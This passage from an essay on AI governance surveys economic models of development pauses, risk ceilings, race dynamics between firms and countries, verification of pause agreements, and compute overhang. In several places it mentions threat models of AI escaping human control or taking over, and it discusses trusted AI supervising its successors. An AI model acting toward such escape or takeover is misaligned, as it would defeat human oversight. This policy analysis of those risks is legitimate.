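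Accelerationists distrust that solution too. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He expects established companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling the plan "Skynet with a press office". Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier companies, so they would not directly burden a start-up, but they could still discourage one from growing large enough to compete. The more general objection, that a power to block training is itself dangerous, applies to every proposal with an effective judge. Courts, several independent assessors and published reasons would reduce the danger, but each would also slow decisions.

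Some critics want liability instead of advance approval. Amodei supports liability but thinks it isn't enough on its own. He is right about the worst cases, because nobody could collect damages after an AI takeover, and a company can't pay more than it owns.

### Too weak, or self-serving

Several politicians think Amodei asks for too little. In The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna demands a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties for companies whose systems break the law. Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, now and in the future. This certification would be a useful condition for going ahead because outsiders could test at least part of it.

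Mowshowitz welcomes embedded evaluators and independent audits but doubts that the tests would have "teeth". A company could write one risk report to satisfy the law and use another to make its real decisions. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He does not explain what evidence would change his mind, which makes the promise hard to rely on.

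Others see the plan as advertising. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Amodei announced the six-week delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and that the company's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The shares rose about 7% that morning, though index funds were also buying them. Anthropic released its newest products on schedule. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay probably happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

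Anthropic's interests don't show that the plan is wrong, because a company can benefit from a good policy. The stronger criticism is that nobody outside the company saw the original pretraining date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. If it isn't satisfied in January, it will extend the delay, but it hasn't published the standard it will use. Its embedded evaluators could confirm the dates, and they could also judge whether Anthropic was ready if the company told them in advance what it had to achieve.

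## How much a slowdown buys: models of pauses, risk limits and rivals

Anthropic's six-week delay, Amodei's waits of 60 to 90 days and the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would all give safety researchers more time, but nobody knows how much each extra month would reduce the danger. A short delay could make AI much safer if safety research is productive, but if it isn't, even a long delay might achieve little while a rival catches up.

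In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models whether a government can promise both a limit on monthly risk and a limit on delay before it knows how productive safety research is. He concludes that it can, but only if it can rule out very low productivity.

### Three uses of the same chips

Gan follows one leading developer through the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff, which starts once AI has fully automated software engineering. At full speed, the developer uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% to make models more capable and 5% for safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research, so capability rises slowly at first and then faster, with the second half of the rise taking only about three months.

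Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which makes every later model less dangerous. The monthly hazard is

λ = (h + k·Ḟ) · e^(−S)

Here h is the state risk of running the current model, Ḟ is how fast capability rises, and k is the step risk per unit of progress. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Slower development adds state risk, because the developer spends more months at each level of capability, but it also allows more safety research before each stronger model arrives. During a pause, the developer still faces state risk but no step risk.

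In the full-speed scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. By the end, the hazard is 1.2 a month, which would mean about a 70% chance of catastrophe if it stayed that high for a month.

### A ceiling and a deadline

In the main example, the government limits the combined hazard from three leading companies to 0.0492 a month, or about a 4.8% chance of catastrophe each month. It also requires each advance in capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. A rival would need about 12 months to catch up with a developer that had stopped completely.

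Without any safety research, the final model's state risk alone would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Reaching the ceiling would take about 5.8 halvings (log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8). If the developer put all its chips into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction about 17 months. The work can't go much faster, because returns diminish. Raising the safety share from 5% to 100% gives researchers 20 times as much computing power, but they learn only 2.7 times as fast.

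The developer has at most 30 months, made up of 18 months of takeoff and 12 months of permitted delay. Under Gan's assumptions the safety work takes 17 months, which fits easily. If safety research were half as productive as he assumes, the work would take 34 months, and no rule could both complete it and keep the delay within 12 months. The work would just fit into 30 months if productivity were 0.57 times his figure. Even that threshold is optimistic, because it assumes that every chip is used for safety, which would leave none for building the final model.

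### Learn first, then replay

Gan proposes that the developer spend the first year only on safety research and then repeat the full-speed path exactly a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can match the full-speed path's research effort with 12.5% of its chips instead of 50% and use the other 87.5% for more safety research.

The table compares versions of this policy. A productivity of 1 is the value Gan uses in his scenario.

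| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Risk of catastrophe | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | None |
| Learn for a year, then use all spare chips for safety | 0.69 | 8% at a productivity of 0.69, 2% at 1 | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then use 40% of chips for safety | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |
| Learn for a year, then use the usual 5% for safety | 1.08 | 9% at a productivity of 1, but breaks the ceiling | 4.7% |

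If the government could rule out any productivity below 0.69, it could promise a risk of about 8% instead of 75%. If it could rule out anything below 1, a much cheaper policy would achieve the same 8%. Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

The 13% loss over five years makes the safest policy look easier than it would be. Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, and the total loss is small only because AI services become so much more valuable afterwards. A company with no customers for that long would need someone else to pay for its chips. Even the policy with the smallest loss gives up about half of all services in the first two years.

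### Which numbers are guesses

The scenario's most important inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements about takeoff, risk and tolerable delay, not measurements. Gan adds his own assumptions about how fast computing power grows, how much it speeds up research, and how much of the danger is state risk rather than step risk.

He also derives the productivity of safety research from the group's guesses. He treats the group's risk limits as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. To cut the risk from 75% to 40%, each month of ordinary safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard, a figure nobody has observed. If the limits reduced the risk only to 60%, safety research would be much less productive, and the same promises could be impossible to keep.

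The overall level of danger matters less for this test. Gan cites one group of forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. Lowering the full-speed risk to those levels, and the ceiling in proportion, doesn't change the required productivity.

It is more doubtful that early knowledge keeps its value, because safety research on today's models may not apply to much stronger ones. If half the knowledge faded by the end of takeoff, the learn-first policy would need higher productivity than Gan assumes. He also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, for example because the final AI is still under control and can help align its successors.

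Uncertainty about productivity also affects which kind of rule is best. A risk ceiling limits danger but allows the delay to grow. Under Gan's version, the delay is 25 months if productivity is half what was assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter. A rule that fixes how companies use their chips keeps to a set schedule, but the risk can change. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer. Making researchers use older models would raise it by 16.8 points.

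Gan also compares the rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works. Fixed shares reduce the risk in every case, by 15 to 71 points. The ceiling's effect ranges from cutting the risk by 74 points to raising it by 24. This weakens the AI Futures Project's case for preferring a risk limit, since fixed shares look cruder but may be more reliable when nobody knows what safety research can achieve.

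### Waiting to learn about unknown harms

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a government that, unlike the one in Gan's model, doesn't know whether a new technology will prove harmful. If it does, industries that have adopted it may be unable to switch back.

In their model, people learn by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is harmful. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, and that a harmful technology causes a disaster at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is harmful falls to about 8%, and after twenty years to about 3%. The best plan in the model is to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, then expand to others as confidence in its safety grows.

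Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption. Its potential damage grows with its abilities, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses little of their value. This result depends on the damage exceeding the benefits once a disaster has happened. Trammell and Aschenbrenner view growth more favourably because, in their model, growth pays for protection.

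Like Jones, they expect private firms to move too quickly unless governments intervene. For instance, a social media company might profit from AI-written disinformation that damages democracy. Taxes tailored to each industry could correct this. If governments can't set them, a temporary ban on the most dangerous uses may still help.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms appear only when people use a technology. Suppose a year of use brings benefits worth 1 and, if the technology is harmful, damage worth 4. If people can't learn from using it, they should use it only when the probability of harm is below 25%. But suppose a year of full use shows whether the technology is harmful, people can stop if it is, and next year's benefits count for 90% as much as this year's. At a 30% probability of harm, the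 expected loss is 0.2 in the first year and the expected gain is 0.63 in the second. Trying the technology is worthwhile up to a probability of harm of about 39%. The formula in Gans's manuscript gives a limit of 61% because of a sign error.

His results depend on whether people can reverse course and where they learn about harm.

| Source of learning | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
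|---|---|---|
| Use in the real world | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if optimistic, but a pessimist may try it sooner |
| Laboratory research | No change | Wait if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, concludes that the case for a pause depends on whether we can learn about the harms during it. This is reasonable for misinformation or the effect of chatbots on schoolwork, because a laboratory can't reproduce how millions of people will react. Like Barnett's comparison with aircraft, the argument fails for an AI takeover, which nobody could reverse. Gans focuses on the more ordinary harms. Together, the two papers support spreading well-understood models fairly quickly but building models that could do irreversible damage much more slowly.

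### An adjustable speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, models a company expanding a technology that it can't later withdraw. Both the expansion and the passage of time reveal whether the technology is dangerous. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may gain more than society if things go well or lose less if they go badly.

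Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the rule that performs best in the worst case is an "adaptive speed limit". The regulator works out the path it would choose using only its own information and forbids the company to go beyond the current point on that path. The limit changes as the regulator learns more. The company can go as slowly as it likes without penalty.

The rule works because a company that wants to go too fast has to stop at the limit. A company that chooses to go more slowly probably has private evidence of danger or sees a benefit in waiting, and society gains from its caution too. Of the rules that offer the same guarantee, this is also the only one the regulator would never have a reason to replace halfway through. Otherwise, companies might take risks now in the hope of easier rules later.

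The proof supports a type of rule but doesn't establish what the limit should be. It guarantees only that society does at least as well as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly, and that guarantee is weak if the regulator knows almost nothing. Amodei's waiting period resembles an adaptive limit because an agency could extend it after bad news, but it doesn't cap how far the technology advances, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit does.

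### Slowing early or late

Delay might achieve more at some stages than at others. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* describes one argument that, if safety work is most useful just before someone builds a dangerous system, it may be best to get as close to that system as possible, then stop and do the work. Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and then pause rests on similar reasoning. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* concludes that a slowdown should maximise the useful work done in such critical periods.

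Even a short pause late in AI development could allow a lot of research. Suppose a developer could run 100,000 AI researchers, each working ten times as fast as a person. In one month of its lead, they could do as much work as 100,000 human researchers would in ten months. But if people had to check every important result, much of that work would have to wait. Systems this capable would also speed up ordinary AI research, so any developer that didn't pause might be only months from superintelligence. The developer that paused could also lose its lead overnight if someone stole a copy of its model.

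The need for safety work may also peak partway through takeoff. Weak systems can't do much damage, and later, trustworthy AI systems may help people align the next ones. The most dangerous stage would be in between, when AI can escape human control but can't yet be trusted to supervise its successors. A developer with a lead of only a few months should then save that time for the dangerous stage, if it can recognise the stage in time.

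Gan compares the benefit and cost of pausing at each point. One extra month of pause reduces total hazard by approximately

m·A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model. With the usual amount of safety research, a month at the start of takeoff saves 0.117 of total hazard. After about month 16, pausing makes matters worse, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the danger still lies ahead.

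He then tests a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its chips from capability research to safety work. Without the pause, the risk is 75% in every case.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that keeps its value | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
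| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting for better models helps noticeably only if they make safety research more productive and early knowledge fades. Even then, perfect timing lowers the risk by just three points. It can also be hard to wait without exceeding a risk limit. In the last case, with a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, a year-long pause keeps the hazard below the ceiling only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. An agency would have little more than two months to recognise the right moment and start the pause.

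Month 0 in this model comes after AI has automated software engineering, so Gan's results aren't evidence against hurrying to that point. They do suggest that a developer should not then continue until danger is close. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* responds similarly to the claim that alignment needs more advanced AI. It argues that people have done little theoretical work on alignment so far, and that if a pause showed they needed stronger systems, they could end it and raise capability slowly. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that time still matters even if AI does most of the research.

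### When rival companies will slow down

In Gan's model, the developer follows the rules, and its rival is represented only by a deadline. Researchers use race models to study what companies would choose. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published one such model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, summarise it as a game in which developers make a single, final decision and may sacrifice safety to finish first.

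Competition can lead developers to cut corners even if they care only about winning safely. In a simple example, two developers that take equal care each have a 50% chance of winning, while one that cuts corners against a careful rival has an 80% chance. A careful winner has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a winner that cut corners has a 40% chance. Against a careful rival, a developer wins safely 45% of the time by staying careful and 48% of the time by cutting corners. Against a rival that cuts corners, the figures are 18% and 30%. Both developers therefore cut corners, which lowers each one's chance of winning safely from 45% to 30% and raises the risk of disaster from 10% to 40%.

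Real companies can watch each other and change speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies choose a speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading company's capability exceeds the level of safety. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and each company will hold back out of self-interest. At risk levels in between, both racing and pacing are possible, and the outcome can depend on what each company expects the other to do. In a pacing equilibrium, a company that has fallen behind races until it catches up, while the leader stops when its AI is so far ahead of safety that continuing is too risky. Once the two companies are level near the safety threshold, they advance together only as fast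 as safety improves.

Even companies that care nothing about the public can profit from pacing together. Suppose both companies' profits grow by 8% a year if they race and 4% if they pace. If racing adds a constant annual disaster risk of more than 4%, both would earn more in expectation by pacing. They might still race if each expected the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain stable even when safety improves almost as fast as companies can develop AI.

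Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that can hide a new model for several months can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Embedded evaluators would reduce the temptation to do so by revealing models that companies use only internally.

The model assumes that both companies know how large the danger is. In practice, a company that thinks the risk is negligible may race even if its rival rightly fears a disaster. Better evidence about the risk could therefore slow AI development without any new law, if the evidence pointed to serious danger and companies believed it.

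### Why an agreement between countries may run out

Rival governments face a similar problem and are less able to inspect each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind the leader. This follower gets about 81% of its early progress from copying the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

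If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. A mutual pause of 12 months, with safety research, lowers it to 27%; 24 months lowers it to 7% and 36 months to 2.3%. These figures depend on the first country to complete takeoff ending the danger from the other, for example by intervening to stop it. If the slower country still finishes its own takeoff, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%, almost as high as in a race. A pause might therefore achieve very little unless the countries also agreed on what would happen after it.

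Each country would also be tempted to restart in secret. Gan values cooperation at 2.5 for each side, an open race at 1, and a successful secret advance at 3.2. A 32% chance of detecting the cheating in time is just enough to deter it, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. This is weak security, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

The agreement becomes harder to maintain even if both sides obey it. Their AI models stay the same, but the number of chips keeps growing, so a secret programme could catch up faster each month. At the start, the leader has 12 months to detect cheating and respond, but this falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. Deterring the other side requires increasingly intensive monitoring, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefits of cooperation.

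| Terms of the agreement | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China has a pause from 2035 to 2040. That pause, at 60 months, is far longer than any of these limits. The limits are not forecasts, because he chose the national payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. When he replaces the assumed risks with those from his own takeoff scenario, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the other side cheat than restart the race, so its threat to respond isn't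 credible.

If the countries were more equal, the terms of an agreement might be fairer, but each side would have even less time to react. A follower with as many chips as the leader, still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is too much for an agreement to begin at Gan's main cost, though one could begin at half that cost. In the nuclear case, by contrast, Zaidi and Dafoe thought equal military power might have made a bargain easier.

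A country that slows down alone also risks letting a rival catch up. In Gan's scenario, a risk ceiling reduces the chance that the leader itself causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. This is because the ceiling slows the leader most near the end of takeoff, when the follower can catch up with very dangerous systems of its own. Requiring the leader to use older models for research instead raises the global risk to 87%. Fixing the leader's capability research at 5% of its chips and safety research at 25% lowers the global risk to 41%, because this spreads the delay across takeoff and allows more safety work.

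The leader could also gain time by making itself harder to copy. Halving the rate at which its methods leak would add 2.9 months to the catch-up time and cut the global risk by 11.2 points in total. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would add 1.3 months and cut the risk by 4.8 points. These results suggest that a government relying on export controls should care just as much about theft, though they don't prove that security is a better use of effort than chip controls, because the two changes aren't equally difficult.

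### Computing power that builds up during a pause

The "overhang" argument against pausing also rests on growing computing power. If companies stop training but keep installing chips, they could use all the accumulated computing power at once when the pause ends. At Gan's growth rate, a two-year pause would leave them with 16 times as much. One training run might then produce a jump in capability that would otherwise have taken several generations of models.

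Such a jump would be a particular problem for anyone planning to use trusted AI systems to supervise slightly stronger ones. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* therefore focuses on the maximum speed takeoff might reach.

How large the jump would be depends on what stops during the pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. Capability might jump to where it would have been without the pause, which would be an overhang, or it might resume growing at its old rate, with no overhang. AI Impacts thinks the result would be somewhere in between. A company that pauses alone can recover its lead if there is a full jump but loses it if there is none, so opponents of a pause can't fully rely on both the overhang and the lost lead as objections.

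*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, rejects the argument that companies should keep advancing as fast as possible so that unused computing power doesn't build up and cause a sudden jump in AI ability later. Even if companies raced, AI could still improve suddenly if it passed a threshold of ability or discovered much more efficient methods. After training any large model, a company could use the same chips to run many copies of it. Building stronger systems as soon as possible also doesn't teach anyone how to make them safe.

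The page also points out that Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to defend rapid progress and then rushed to build far more computing capacity, which would make any future overhang larger. This is a good reason to doubt that the argument explains OpenAI's motives, but it doesn't show the argument is wrong.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the extra chips can even reduce risk. If safety research achieves nothing and a company pauses for a year at the start of takeoff, the risk falls by 4.7 points. The company spends an extra year with a fairly safe model, and the extra chips then take it through the later, more dangerous stages faster. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk instead, because the company spends the year with a more dangerous model.

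This result assumes that step risk per month rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow, a rapid catch-up could be much more dangerous. Limiting speed after the pause as well is safer. The learn-first policy does this by repeating the original path and using the spare chips for safety research, but it requires a government to keep enforcing limits when companies expect them to end.

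A treaty could instead limit the number of chips. This would reduce the overhang and give each country more time to respond to cheating. But it would make learning first harder, because the developer would no longer have the extra chips that let it repeat the original path while continuing safety research.
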